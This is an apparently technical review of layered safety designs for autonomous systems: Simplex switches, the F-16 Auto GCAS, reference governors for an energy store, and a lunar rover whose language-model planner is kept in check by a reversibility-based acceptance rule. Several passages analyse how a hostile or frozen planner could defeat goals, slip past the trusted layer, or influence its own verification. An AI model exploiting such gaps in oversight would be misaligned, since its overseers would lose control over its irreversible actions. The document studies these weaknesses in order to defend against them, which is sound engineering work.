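Phan and colleagues apply Simplex to a planner directly. Their simulated rover has to visit a list of targets without running out of power, and it has no map of obstacles or charging stations. The backup for the planner sends the rover back to the last station it passed. The only route that the rover knows to be clear is the one it came by, so it records its positions and retraces them. The switch acts when the battery level B satisfies

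B ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + (1 + ε)F.

F is the energy used since the last station, and ε allows for errors in retracing the route. E₁ covers driving on until the next decision, E₂ covers turning round, and E₃ covers driving back over that extra stretch. In the simulation, these last three terms add up to about 5.6 units, and a full battery holds 100.

In the reported run, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of energy and reached the station with 0.07 left. Phan and colleagues take this as a sign that the threshold is tight, which it is because they set ε to zero. If the return journey had used 1% more energy than expected, the rover would have stopped short.

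The backup also roughly halves the rover's range. Starting with a full battery, the rover has to turn back after using about 47 units, unless it passes another station first. It can't go to a target that takes 60 units to reach, even if there is an undiscovered station just beyond it.

Separate switches for the planner and the driving skill would not be enough. The planner's threshold is valid only if the return journey uses at most (1 + ε)F, and the ordinary driving skill does not guarantee this. When the planner's backup takes over, the system must therefore replace the driving skill with the one that retraces the route. Phan and colleagues express this dependence as an assume-guarantee contract and use it to prove that the rover never runs out of power.

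*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for systems with several such switches and applies it to a surveillance drone. One switch protects the route planner, so that planned routes avoid obstacles. Another protects the flying skill, so that the drone stays close to its route. A third makes the drone land when its battery is low. The team tested the software in simulation and on a real drone, and the drone remained safe when they inserted bugs into the untrusted parts. The case study is mild because the obstacles don't move, the software knows where they are, and there is no wind.

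### When taking over does not help

Stopping is the obvious recovery skill for a ground robot, but some machines can't stop and some places are dangerous to stop in. Fixed-wing aircraft have to keep flying, so their backup may be to circle in clear air. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that retreats to a safe orbit around the satellite it is visiting. A robot that stops on a railway crossing could be hit by a train, so its region R has to exclude any state from which braking would leave it on the crossing.

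Takeovers can also repeat forever. If a planner keeps sending the delivery robot towards a closed gate, the backup keeps stopping the robot and returning control. Nobody gets hurt, but the parcel never arrives. The switch cannot detect this failure, because eventually finishing a task, with no deadline, is a liveness property. Phan and colleagues therefore set a deadline and extend their design to ensure that the rover visits all its targets in time.

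Giving the main controller information about the backup can also reduce unnecessary takeovers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier system, Neural Simplex, in which the backup sends the main controller limited information for this purpose. Sharing this information doesn't weaken the safety proof as long as the switch never relies on how the main controller uses it.

Handing control back too early causes rapid switching. Suppose the delivery robot must not exceed 4 m/s, the switch checks ten times a second, and the main controller always accelerates. The robot then alternates between accelerating and braking about five times a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such switching can wear out actuators and be unpleasant for passengers.

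Desai and colleagues prevent it by defining a smaller, safer region that the system has to reach before the main controller takes over again. If the robot has to slow to 3 m/s first, and it speeds up and brakes at 1 m/s², each cycle takes 2 seconds instead of a fifth of a second, but its average speed falls from nearly 4 m/s to 3.5 m/s.

Another option is a filter that changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues recommend such filters because they intervene smoothly, but Jäger and colleagues say filters can also cause rapid switching.

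### Stopping safely and stopping in the right place

A robot that can always brake safely may still be unable to stop where it is supposed to. In *Planning to Stop*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) study a rectangular robot, 0.90 m by 0.62 m, that must go through a doorway, turn and stop within 5 cm of a given point. Their program certifies a plan only if it can prove safety and arrival separately. For safety, the robot's whole body must stay clear of obstacles throughout the movement and during any emergency braking that the plan allows. For arrival, every position and heading in which the robot might stop must be within the goal's tolerances.

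An emergency stop halfway is safe but counts as an abort. Checking only the final stop would not make the robot safe to interrupt, because when it brakes mid-turn, its corners pass through different parts of the doorway.

Within 15 seconds, the program certified 61 of 139 tasks taken from real floor plans, compared with 44 for a simpler version. With a tolerance of 15 cm instead of 5 cm, it certified 102. The program may have run out of time on the remaining tasks, so they are not necessarily impossible. One conventional planner found routes for 119 of the 139 tasks, but only 13 led to certificates. The program had to convert each route into its own format and change how it ended before trying to certify it, so the other 106 routes were not necessarily dangerous.

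Zheng and colleagues also ran 710 simulations in which a robot followed routes taken from certified plans. It collided twice, both times on the same task and with disturbances added. The robot's controller did not carry out the certified movements exactly, so the certificate did not apply to the robot's actual movements.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex design in service on F-16s since 2014. The pilot is the main controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

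In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, published by the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights. If real emergencies resemble the tests, the failure rate is below about 0.2% per recovery, with 95% confidence. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory that developed the system, reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, from the laboratory's industrial partner, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. These totals are strong evidence that the system works in service, but they don't show how often it failed to act or acted unnecessarily.

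The developers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions", in that order. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. The developers therefore had to find out how late a recovery could start and still prevent a collision. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers decided from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In a dive like the student's, at more than 900 feet per second, an aircraft loses at least 1,350 feet of height in 1.5 seconds.

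One backup can also create a danger that another is meant to prevent. A manoeuvre that avoids a second aircraft may steer the aircraft into the ground, so AFRL developed a combined system that considers both threats. AFRL demonstrated it in flight tests in 2017, but could not put it into service because it lacked a suitable data link for sharing aircraft positions.

Auto GCAS does not give a worst-case guarantee, because it can be switched off and does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. These exceptions make sense with a trained pilot in charge, but if an uncertified planner were in charge, the trusted layer would have to confirm for itself that each exception applied. Otherwise the planner could disable the protection by wrongly reporting that the aircraft was landing.

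## An energy store whose safety ignores the planner and whose goal depends on it

A Simplex switch passes on the planner's command or replaces it with one from a backup controller. Takayama and colleagues instead keep one trusted controller running all the time and limit how fast the planner's target can change. Their central claim is that the lower layer can keep the system safe by itself, whatever the planner commands. Reaching the goal requires both layers, and each depends on certain guarantees from the other.

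Their example is an energy store in which a battery and a supercapacitor share a DC bus, the line that connects them to the electrical load. The battery stores energy for long periods but adjusts slowly, so the supercapacitor absorbs rapid changes. The store is safe if the bus voltage stays between 380 and 420 V, the supercapacitor's current stays within 12 A in either direction, and the battery's current stays within its own limit. The goal is to bring the battery's charge to a target level and hold it there. The planner is a model predictive controller, a program that optimises the next few moves, makes the first one, and plans again.

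### A governor for the target

The design has four main signals. The planner's reference r is the target it sends, which changes only once per sampling period. The filtered reference v is the target the trusted controller follows. The state x contains the voltage, the two currents and the two charge levels. The disturbance w is any unpredicted influence on the system and stays within a known bound. In the general design, the controller computes its commands from x and v and never receives r.

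A reference governor determines how v follows r. Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky (2026), in *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments*, call a target safe for a given state if the system would never break a limit were that target held constant. One simple governor picks the safe target closest to r at every step. The classical governor in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) predicts the system's response and moves the target as far towards r as it can without the predicted response breaking a constraint. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (2014) introduced a version that sets the speed of v with a formula.

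Takayama and colleagues use this explicit version. Let e be the tracking error, which is the gap between the quantities being regulated and v. A function V(e) expresses the size of the error as one number. While v stands still, V falls until it reaches a low level V_h, below which the disturbance can keep the error alive. Γ(v) is the largest value of V at which no error of that size could break a limit. If V(e) = eᵀPe and the limit has the form cᵀe ≤ d(v), then

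Γ(v) = d(v)² / (cᵀP⁻¹c),

where d(v) is the room left between v and the limit. With several limits, the smallest Γ counts. The governor then moves v at the rate

dv/dt = g · max(0, Γ(v) − V(e)) · ρ(r, v),

where g is a constant. *Spacecraft Attitude Control with Nonconvex Constraints* (2019) explains the other two factors. The middle one is the dynamic safety margin, which measures how safe it is to move the target now. The last one, ρ, is the navigation field, which gives the direction to move it in.

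Suppose V(e) is the square of the voltage error, v is at 410 V and the planner asks for 1,000 V. The 420 V limit is 10 V away, so Γ is 100. If the bus is 6 V behind v, V is 36 and the margin is 64, so v rises. If the bus is still 6 V behind when v reaches 414 V, Γ has fallen to 36, the margin is zero and v stops. The bus then catches up, V falls and v can move again. v rises no faster for a request of 1,000 V than for one of 415 V, because the pull towards r is equally strong for all but the nearest targets.

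The proof generalises this example. To leave the set of states where V(e) ≤ Γ(v), the system would have to cross the edge, where V(e) = Γ(v). The margin is zero there, so v stands still and Γ stays constant. V is falling because it is above V_h, so the system moves back inside. The argument holds for every r, even if the planner has frozen and r never changes. The quadrotor's error bound needed a cap on the speed of the planner's point, whereas the governor sets the speed of v itself.

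One step of the proof needs care if the planner is hostile. V exceeds V_h at the edge only if Γ(v) does, so v must stay far enough from each limit that the disturbance alone could not carry the system across. Takayama and colleagues assume this, but their navigation field makes the pull towards r stronger than the push away from the limits. In a calm period, a planner that keeps requesting 1,000 V would therefore draw v closer and closer to 420 V, and a later disturbance could take the bus over the limit. The governor can prevent this by stopping v slightly short of the limit. In the paper's first simulation, the disturbance can hold the voltage up to 0.27 V away from v, so v would have to stop at 419.73 V.

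The governor makes targets near a limit slow to reach. In the example, if the bus keeps up with v, the speed of v is proportional to the square of its distance from 420 V, so each halving of that distance takes twice as long as the one before. For the bus to reach a target quickly, the planner has to choose one well inside the limits.

### Why the filter acts on the target

Many safety filters change the controller's command to the machine rather than its target. Takayama and colleagues object that this undermines the separation between the layers. The planner relies on a model in which the controller brings the system close to the target within a known time. If a filter overrides the supercapacitor's command halfway through, the system no longer responds as modeled. A governor leaves the controller's response to its target unchanged, so the system still follows the planner's targets, though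 perhaps later than requested.

Nakano, Garone and Notomista (2026) give another reason in *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility*. A common kind of filter that computes a safe command from moment to moment can reach a state where no permitted command is safe, especially if the actuators are weak or two constraints conflict. A governor that starts in a safe state can always stay safe by holding the target still. University of Colorado Boulder's *Reference Governors* adds the practical advantage that the designers of the lower layer can concentrate on stability, while the guidance layer can specify goals in fairly general terms.

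But holding the target still does not help the system reach it. Nakano and colleagues prove that v reaches r if the set of permitted targets is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and r lies inside it. They warn that in more complicated surroundings, preventing v from stalling near a constraint takes careful design. Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky prove that v reaches r in finite time, but only if r is constant and strictly within the limits, so their guarantee does not cover a planner that keeps changing r.

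### Promises in both directions

Mazo, Compton and colleagues (2024), in *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures*, had already used contracts to define the interfaces between layers that work at different timescales, so that engineers can design each layer separately. Takayama and colleagues organise their contract around the difference between safety and completion. It contains four promises:

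| Promise | Layer responsible | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays in the safe set | Lower layer | A disturbance within its bound |
| The output is within ε_L of r at the end of each period | Lower layer | The same bound, small changes in r and enough time |
| Each r is within r̄ of the previous one | Planner | Its optimisation having a solution |
| The charge approaches its goal | Planner | Prediction errors of at most ε_E |

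The planner guarantees small changes, which the lower layer needs to track accurately. In turn, accurate tracking in one period keeps the planner's prediction error for the next within ε_E.

The formal definition puts the lower layer's two guarantees in one contract that assumes small changes in r, so a large change would void both, including safety. The safety theorem is stronger because it doesn't use that assumption. Engineers who adopt the scheme would do better to write safety as a separate contract that assumes only a bounded disturbance.

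The upward handshake also requires the planner's sampling period T_s to be at least the lower layer's settling time, which is the time v takes to reach r plus the time the remaining error takes to decay. If the planner measures sooner, the system is still moving and the prediction can be off by more than ε_E. Engineers can meet this requirement by making the controller settle faster or the planner sample less often.

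The proof uses induction over sampling periods to avoid circular reasoning, because progress depends on tracking and tracking depends on the planner making only small changes. Suppose all the promises have held up to the start of a period. A constraint in the optimisation keeps the change in r small, even if the planner's predictions are poor. The lower layer then has enough time to follow this small change, so the output is within ε_L of r by the end of the period. The planner's next measurement is therefore within ε_E of its prediction, and its next optimisation still has a solution.

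In each period, the quantity that the planner minimises falls by an amount that increases with the charge's distance from its goal, minus an allowance for prediction error. The charge therefore gets within a certain distance of its goal in a finite number of periods. That distance depends on ε_E, and the guarantee holds if the goal's tolerance is larger than that distance.

The battery's current provides a simple example. Its controller changes the current at λ times the gap between the actual and requested values, so the gap shrinks exponentially. If the current can change by at most U amps per second, the gap must never exceed U/λ. The paper therefore limits each change in the planner's target to

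(U/λ)(1 − e^(−λT_s)).

If U = 30 A/s and λ = 6 per second, the gap may be up to 5 A. After half a second, a 5 A gap has shrunk to about 0.25 A, so the planner can move its target by about 4.75 A without the gap exceeding 5 A. If the planner updates every tenth of a second, the gap shrinks only to about 2.7 A between updates, and the target can move by at most about 2.3 A.

### Simulating the store

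Takayama and colleagues first tested the lower layer alone, with v held constant. The voltage started 3 V from its target, and a disturbance continually changed the supercapacitor's current at up to 3 A/s. The error entered the predicted invariant set after 0.97 seconds and stayed there for the rest of the test. Under an adversarial disturbance, V reached only 41% of V_h, so the bound was about twice as large as necessary.

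The second simulation added the planner, which updated every 0.1 seconds and planned 20 steps ahead. The load rose from zero to 5 A in 0.3 seconds, with a 2 Hz oscillation on top. The planner's goal was to accumulate 5 A·s of charge in the battery over 4 seconds. The battery reached that charge at about 4 seconds without overshooting, and the bus voltage stayed between 400.00 and 400.01 V. V peaked at 0.017, compared with a V_h of 0.50 and a Γ of 9.3.

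This is weak evidence for the claim about arbitrary planners, which therefore depends on the proof. The voltage target was 400 V throughout, so the governor never had to hold v back, and the planner sent only sensible commands.

The completion theorem does not cover this run either, because the sampling period of 0.1 seconds is shorter than the certified settling time. Even with the most favourable assumption about overshoot, the error at the start of a period would have to be less than a tenth of a volt for the condition to hold. The planner still succeeded because the controller uses feedforward. It knows the load and the battery current, so it cancels their effect instead of waiting for the voltage to drift, which left hardly any error to settle.

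Takayama and colleagues conclude that the timing condition is conservative when feedforward is this effective. They attribute this to the allowance for overshoot and to a bound that treats errors in every direction alike. They suggest deriving a new settling time that accounts for feedforward. That settling time would depend on how accurate the controller's estimate of the load is, since any part of the load it fails to cancel adds to the disturbance.

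The timing condition can be met. With a retuned and much faster controller, the certified settling time is 0.43 seconds, so a planner that updates every 0.5 seconds satisfies it. Takayama and colleagues fitted the overshoot factor in this calculation, 29.2, to one simulated run, but the controller's equations give a worst case of about 70. With that value, the paper's formula gives a settling time of about 0.48 seconds, so the condition still holds, but narrowly.

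### A planner that wants the store to fail

A hostile planner can make the store useless by holding the battery's target current at zero, or by alternating between charging and discharging so that the charge ends each cycle where it began. It can do either with changes small enough to satisfy the contract while keeping every current within its limit. The lower layer accepts these commands because its guarantees don't cover the charge target. If the planner's optimisation has no solution, the system keeps the previous target, which is safe but suspends progress until the planner finds a new one, and a hostile planner may never do so.

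Such a planner can also do harm in the case study, because the governor filters only the voltage target, and the planner's current target goes directly to the battery's controller. The paper's proof that the battery's current never has to change too fast therefore relies on the planner keeping its changes to this target small. With the figures above, a sudden change of 10 A would require the battery's current to change at 60 A/s, twice the limit.

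The current limits are also constraints in the planner's optimisation. The supercapacitor has to make up the difference between the load's current and the battery's. If the load draws 5 A and the planner sets the battery to 20 A, the supercapacitor has to absorb 15 A, which is over its 12 A limit, and changing the voltage target can't fix that.

The lower layer can close this gap by checking the battery's target before using it. It would limit each change to r̄, keep the target within the battery's own range, and use its own measurement of the load to keep the supercapacitor within 12 A. Filtering the battery's target through a governor would also work, and the general theorem would then apply. Either way, these limits would no longer depend on the planner.

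The charge levels are a harder problem. Takayama and colleagues leave them out of the safe set, arguing that a violation is a failure of energy management and does no immediate damage. But the supercapacitor can steady the voltage only while it is neither empty nor full. If the planner holds the battery current at zero while the load draws 5 A, the supercapacitor has to supply 300 A·s every minute until it runs out and the lower layer loses control of the voltage. A planner that freezes could cause this. To prevent it, the lower layer needs a recovery skill that uses the battery to restore the supercapacitor's charge, or disconnects the load if the battery can't. This skill has to start while the supercapacitor still has enough charge to steady the voltage until the battery takes over.

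## A lunar rover that verifies only actions it cannot undo

Limiting how fast a target can change works for a voltage but not for a repair, because a robot can't pull a module out of its bay gradually. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) protect equipment by sorting the robot's actions by whether it can undo them. The planner may act on a guess if the robot can undo the action, but otherwise the robot has to check the facts first.

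The method is called asymmetric knowledge-level replanning, or AKR. The planner is a language model that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a simulated base near the Moon's south pole. Spacecraft have relied on procedures that engineers check before launch. When something unforeseen happens, the spacecraft stop and wait for instructions from Earth. A language model can instead work out a new repair without waiting.

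### A module in a live power unit

In the main example, a breaker trips in one of the base's power units. The rover resets it, and it trips again within seconds because a module inside the unit has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare doesn't work. The only working modules of the right kind are in units that are switched on. Pulling one out would damage the connector in a way the rover can't repair, so the flight rules require permission from people on Earth, who must decide whether to accept the damage.

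A reply takes 308.5 seconds, nearly all of which the flight controllers spend on their review. Earth is about to set and won't rise again for 13.4 days, so the rover must send its request at least 308.5 seconds before Earth sets.

A planner that acts on assumptions may pull out the good module while the request is still on its way, and Earth may then refuse. Under AKR, the rover leaves the good module alone until the reply arrives. Meanwhile it removes the failed module from the tripped unit, which has no power, so the rover could put the module back.

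The rover's only other irreversible action is handing over cargo at its destination, where a lock holds the item in place. Driving, docking, pressing buttons, moving items between supports and swapping modules in unpowered units all count as reversible. Engineers write this list and each action's preconditions, and the language model can't change them.

### What the rover knows

The software keeps a table, κ, of about 360 statements, such as "the habitat stand is empty", each marked true, false or undecided. The table starts with facts that engineers have surveyed, such as the positions of the power units, and after that only measurements can change it. The inventory and statements from the planner never enter κ. The planner receives the inventory only as a set of guesses to plan with.

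After each action, the software labels every intended effect as verified, refuted or unverified. To verify that the rover has picked something up, for example, it checks how far the jaws closed, whether the arm rose by at least 5 cm and how the camera image moved. It ignores the skill's own report of success. If the measurements are inconclusive, the software records the effect as undecided, even if it was previously recorded as true or false. After an unclear attempt to pick something up, the software may therefore have no definite record of whether the rover is holding anything.

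The acceptance rule treats undecided statements differently for the two kinds of action. With each precondition p written as a statement that should be true, the software

- runs a reversible action unless κ(p) = false for some precondition p;
- runs an irreversible action only if κ(p) = true for every precondition p.

So the rover may reach for a spare in the slot where the inventory lists one, because finding the slot empty wastes only a few seconds. It must not hand over cargo at a stand just because the inventory lists the stand as empty. To keep the rover from repeating a bad guess, if a reversible action fails while one of its preconditions is undecided, the software has to measure that precondition before another action can rely on it.

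The resulting safe menu is based on reversibility and grows as the rover learns more. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) explains that reversibility is useful because reversible actions keep a system out of dead ends, which are states from which it can no longer reach its goal. AKR also needs no backup controller, since withholding an irreversible action leaves the equipment as it was.

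Huang and colleagues compare AKR with two simpler rules. The cautious rule comes from the K-replanner, which Bonet and Geffner (2011) introduced in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*. The K-replanner makes convenient assumptions while planning but carries out an action only when its preconditions are known to be true. The optimistic rule comes from the planner FF-Replan and accepts any action whose preconditions are not known to be false. AKR uses the cautious rule for irreversible actions and the optimistic rule for the rest.

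### Finding the cheapest check

When the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, the software looks for the quickest set of measurements that would settle them all. Let U be the set of undecided preconditions and t the current time. Each measurement σ takes c(σ) seconds and must start by its deadline w(σ). The software minimises

c(σ₁) + c(σ₂) + … + c(σₖ)

over all sequences that together settle everything in U and start every measurement before its deadline. U is small, so the program can simply try every combination.

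Reading the serial plate at a support takes 5.7 seconds and reveals whether the support is occupied and what is on it. Identifying an item that the rover is already holding takes 153.6 seconds, because the rover has to put it down, read its plate and pick it up again. A request to Earth also counts as a measurement, and takes 308.5 seconds to reveal whether the rover has permission.

Deadlines make the order important. Suppose Earth sets at 925 seconds, so the rover must start any request for permission by 616.5 seconds. At 612 seconds, the planner proposes an action that needs both permission and a plate reading. The rover can do both only if it sends the request first, because reading the plate first would delay the request until 617.7 seconds.

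Some measurements have preconditions. The rover can read a plate only when it has docked at the support with empty jaws. Otherwise, the software gives the planner a temporary goal of meeting these conditions using only reversible actions.

### Certified holds

The rover stops in a certified hold if no sequence of measurements can determine in time whether the preconditions are met, if Earth refuses a request, or if the planner proposes one too late. A certified hold identifies a blocked action and includes a proof that no policy that requires verified preconditions could carry out that action during the rest of the mission, whereas an ordinary safe hold shows only that the robot has run out of procedures.

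The certificate covers only that action, not the whole mission. The algorithm stops after any refused or late request and doesn't check whether another repair would work without permission. A bad planner could therefore end a mission by requesting permission it didn't need.

A hold can also cause a long delay. In two of three runs of the repair with an early Earth-set, the request went out in time and the repair succeeded. In the third, the planner proposed the request at 723.5 seconds, 107 seconds too late, and the rover went into a hold a tenth of a second later. It would have to wait nearly two weeks before it could send another request.

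### Three theorems

The safety theorem guarantees that no irreversible action runs with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. It assumes that the surveyed facts are correct, that actions change only what engineers have declared they change, and that every conclusive measurement is right. Equipment can also change by itself, as when a unit overheats, so the software reads telemetry before every action, and the theorem assumes that nothing changes between that reading and the action. Under these conditions, κ starts without errors and no update can introduce one, so any precondition that κ lists as true is true.

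The cost theorem gives a lower bound on the time that any equally cautious policy must spend gathering the information it needs before an irreversible action. AKR's choice of measurements achieves this bound unless a physical action would settle one of the preconditions faster. This theorem doesn't depend on the planner either.

The completion theorem does. It requires a complete planner, which means one that finds a valid plan within a set length whenever such a plan exists. It also requires that a valid plan exists at every stage, that the rover can reach every measurement it needs, and that each action has some chance of succeeding and being clearly seen to succeed. Every run then ends, with probability 1, either with the goal verified or in a certified hold. If no action fails along the way, it ends within

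4P + 2S + X + 2

rounds of planning, where P is the number of statements in κ, S is the number of possible measurements and X is the greatest number of times that equipment can change by itself. For these missions the limit is about 1,500 rounds. In 1,000 trials, no run needed more than 25.

Nobody can prove that a language model is a complete planner. If it isn't, the rover may fail to finish its repair, but the safety theorem still holds.

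### Tests with wrong records and faulty plans

Huang and colleagues call an action hazardous if it is irreversible and the rover starts it while a precondition is false. To look for such actions in large numbers, they replaced the rover with a simple random model and the language model with a search program. They then corrupted up to 100% of the inventory entries, or up to 100% of the plans with an irreversible action. They corrupted a plan by moving the irreversible action to the front or deleting the measurement before it.

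In 21,000 trials with correct sensors, AKR carried out no hazardous action. These trials satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design, so they mainly confirm that the software follows the rule. The verify-everything rule had no hazardous actions either.

The optimistic rule led to hazardous actions in 7.4% to 8.3% of trials across the planner fault rates tested, and in about the same share with no planner faults. Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 of its hazardous trials from the main experiment, including those with sensor errors. In 1,405 of them, the false precondition had never been checked, and in 616 a check had been inconclusive. False inventory entries accounted for the other 12, and the deliberate planner faults for none. Even without those faults, only 48 of the search program's 1,938 plans with an irreversible action included a measurement before it. The danger came from accepting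 unknown preconditions, which also gave the planner little reason to check them.

In a further 28,000 trials of the power-unit repair, Earth refused half of all requests. AKR never removed the good module without permission. In all but one trial, the optimistic rule removed it before the reply arrived, and Earth would have refused in 14,169 of those trials.

The team also ran the language model with a detailed physical simulation of the rover. In 58 runs, AKR withheld 23 irreversible actions because a precondition was undecided. The language model proposed 19 of these in normal operation, and the researchers inserted the other four. Some of the 23 would have been harmless. Under the optimistic rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous: two removals from a live unit and six handovers at an occupied stand.

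None of the 58 AKR runs contained a hazardous action, but that alone can't rule out hazardous actions in up to about 5% of runs. The stronger evidence is the proof, together with measurements of how well its assumptions hold.

### The price in time

Huang and colleagues ran nine missions three times under each rule. Each mission involved an unexpected fault, an occupied destination or a wrong inventory. The time ratio compares a run's time with that of the fastest successful run of the same mission under any of the three rules.

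| | Verify everything | Optimistic | AKR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of 27 | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Median mission time | 1,098 s | 801 s | 991 s |
| Median time ratio | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Median number of physical actions | 32 | 21 | 24 |

AKR's median mission time is 24% longer than the optimistic rule's, although its median time ratio is slightly better. The extra time is concentrated in a few missions. Five of the nine missions never required a check before an irreversible action, and AKR's median run was faster than the optimistic rule's on four of those five.

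The largest difference was on a delivery for which the inventory had mixed up the locations of three items. AKR took a median of 1,177 seconds and the optimistic rule 412. AKR required only one check, a 5.7-second plate reading, but the planner had already picked up the cargo, and the rover needs empty jaws to read a plate. Putting the cargo back, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took more than 480 seconds. The cost theorem doesn't cover this detour, because its minimum applies only to the checks, not to getting into position. A planner that read the plate before picking up the cargo would have avoided the detour.

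Verifying everything was slow for a similar reason. Most of the lost time went on extra physical actions around the checks made before reversible actions. The 21 sets of these checks added only 68.6 seconds of measurement in total. Before irreversible actions, this approach made the same number of checks as AKR and spent the same 39.9 seconds on them over 27 runs.

On routine jobs, AKR is slower than a fixed procedure. Conventional procedures written in PLEXIL, a language for executing spacecraft plans, completed routine deliveries in a median of 464 seconds, against 1,201 for AKR. Routine repairs took 251 seconds with the conventional procedures and 263 with AKR. But the original procedures completed none of the seven missions with unexpected faults or an occupied destination, while AKR completed 20 of its 21 runs on them. In one run, a battery unit overheated after the rover had replaced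 its failed module. Earth had already set, but the planner needed only reversible actions. It opened a cooling shutter, waited three minutes and reset the unit.

All these times exclude the language model's planning calls, because the simulation stopped the clock during each one. In the median run, these calls took 744 seconds under AKR, 1,080 under the verify-everything rule and 681 under the optimistic rule. This delay can't make an irreversible action unsafe, since the software checks the deadline and the preconditions when it acts. But on a real mission the calls would use up time before Earth sets, so planners would more often send their requests too late.

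### How caution can leave no valid plan

Verifying everything sometimes made a mission impossible. In the random trials with correct sensors, 328 runs under this rule reached the limit on planning calls, and in 319 of those the rover lacked information about whether it was holding something or what it was holding.

The rover can read a plate only if it knows that its jaws are empty. It can identify an item it is holding only if it knows of a free support where it can put the item down. If it knows neither, it can't make either measurement. It could empty its jaws by putting the item on a support that is probably free, but the rule forbids this until the rover has verified that the support is free. The researchers examined 30 such situations, and an exhaustive search found no valid plan in 29 of them.

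Bonet and Geffner proved that their planner reaches its goal in problems where known facts stay known and the system can always get from any state to any other. The rover loses knowledge whenever a measurement is inconclusive, so their proof doesn't apply. AKR escapes the deadlock by letting the rover put the item down on a support it hasn't checked. None of AKR's trials with correct sensors reached the limit on planning calls.

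### Wrong measurements

The safety theorem assumes that conclusive measurements are always right. In the detailed simulation, 40 of 5,537 sensor readings (0.72%) were wrong. Huang and colleagues then added errors to the random trials. AKR took no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates up to 2%. It took two in 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. An error is dangerous only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true, so most errors cause no hazard.

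This margin depends on the errors being independent, as they were in the trials. Real errors often share a cause. A low sun could cast a shadow across a stand and spoil every reading there, so a second look would repeat the mistake. The simulation kept the sun at a fixed height, and Huang and colleagues list low sun and correlated errors as future work.

The planner may also influence the measurements. The rover can ask questions about its camera images, and the same language model that plans the mission answers them. If such an answer could settle a precondition of an irreversible action, the guarantee would depend on the model interpreting the images correctly and reporting them truthfully. The tests suggest that camera answers can't settle the preconditions of handovers, because a camera question takes only 0.02 seconds and the software would otherwise have chosen it over a 5.7-second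 plate reading. Engineers who adopt the design should explicitly bar the model's answers from settling preconditions of irreversible actions.

### Actions on the wrong list

The rover wastes time on checks if engineers wrongly list an action as irreversible, but it acts without any check if they wrongly list one as reversible. The second mistake is easy to make because an action may be reversible in most places but not all. The lunar rover's list counts driving as reversible, for example, but in 2009 the Mars rover Spirit was driving when its wheels broke through a crust into soft sand. After trying for months to free it, NASA declared it a stationary science platform.

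The paper's formal definition makes this mistake more likely. It calls an action irreversible only if the robot can't undo it from any state in which the action's preconditions hold. Driving doesn't count, because the rover can usually drive back. A more cautious definition would include any action that the robot might be unable to undo from some permitted state. Engineers could then divide such actions into safe and unsafe versions, as Huang and colleagues do with modules. Removing a module is reversible if the unit is off and irreversible if it is on, and the software can use telemetry to determine which case applies. Spirit had no equivalent signal on its route to show which drives it could undo.

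A program can't easily produce the list either. Med and colleagues report that deciding whether an action with a predictable outcome can be undone is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. They prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete when outcomes are uncertain and the robot needs a guaranteed way back, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Even a perfect answer would apply only to the model, which may not include soft sand.

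Human judgements of reversibility are also uncertain. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 software tools for AI agents into five levels of reversibility. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 148 tools with help from an AI model. His ratings matched the draft list for 75 tools, and he rated 67 as harder to undo and six as easier. This wasn't an independent check, but it suggests that a first draft can be too optimistic. Waghmare and Sufi also found that the listed method for undoing a saved change in Git, a version-control program, didn't fully restore the earlier state if a merge was in progress.

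Waghmare and Sufi point out that a reversible action may harm people before anyone undoes it, so they don't treat reversibility as a substitute for judging severity. The lunar base has no crew, which makes AKR's division more reasonable there than in a kitchen. Even so, a rover that drives into a power unit can't undo the collision by driving back. The driving skill has to prevent collisions without help from the acceptance rule.

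### Failed actions that change the scene

AKR prevents deadlocks by letting the planner guess, on the assumption that a reversible action with a false precondition stops without changing anything. That is probably true when an arm reaches into an empty slot, but it may not be when the arm puts an item on an occupied support. In the tests of the optimistic rule, all six handovers at an occupied stand left the cargo on the ground, and the rover has no skill for picking it up from there. Placing an item on an ordinary support is a similar movement, yet AKR allows it without checking that the support is free, so the rover could lose its cargo the same way.

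An unexpected change can also undermine the safety theorem. Suppose the rover pushes a container off one support and onto a stand that κ lists as empty. κ is now wrong, so the software may accept a handover at that stand.

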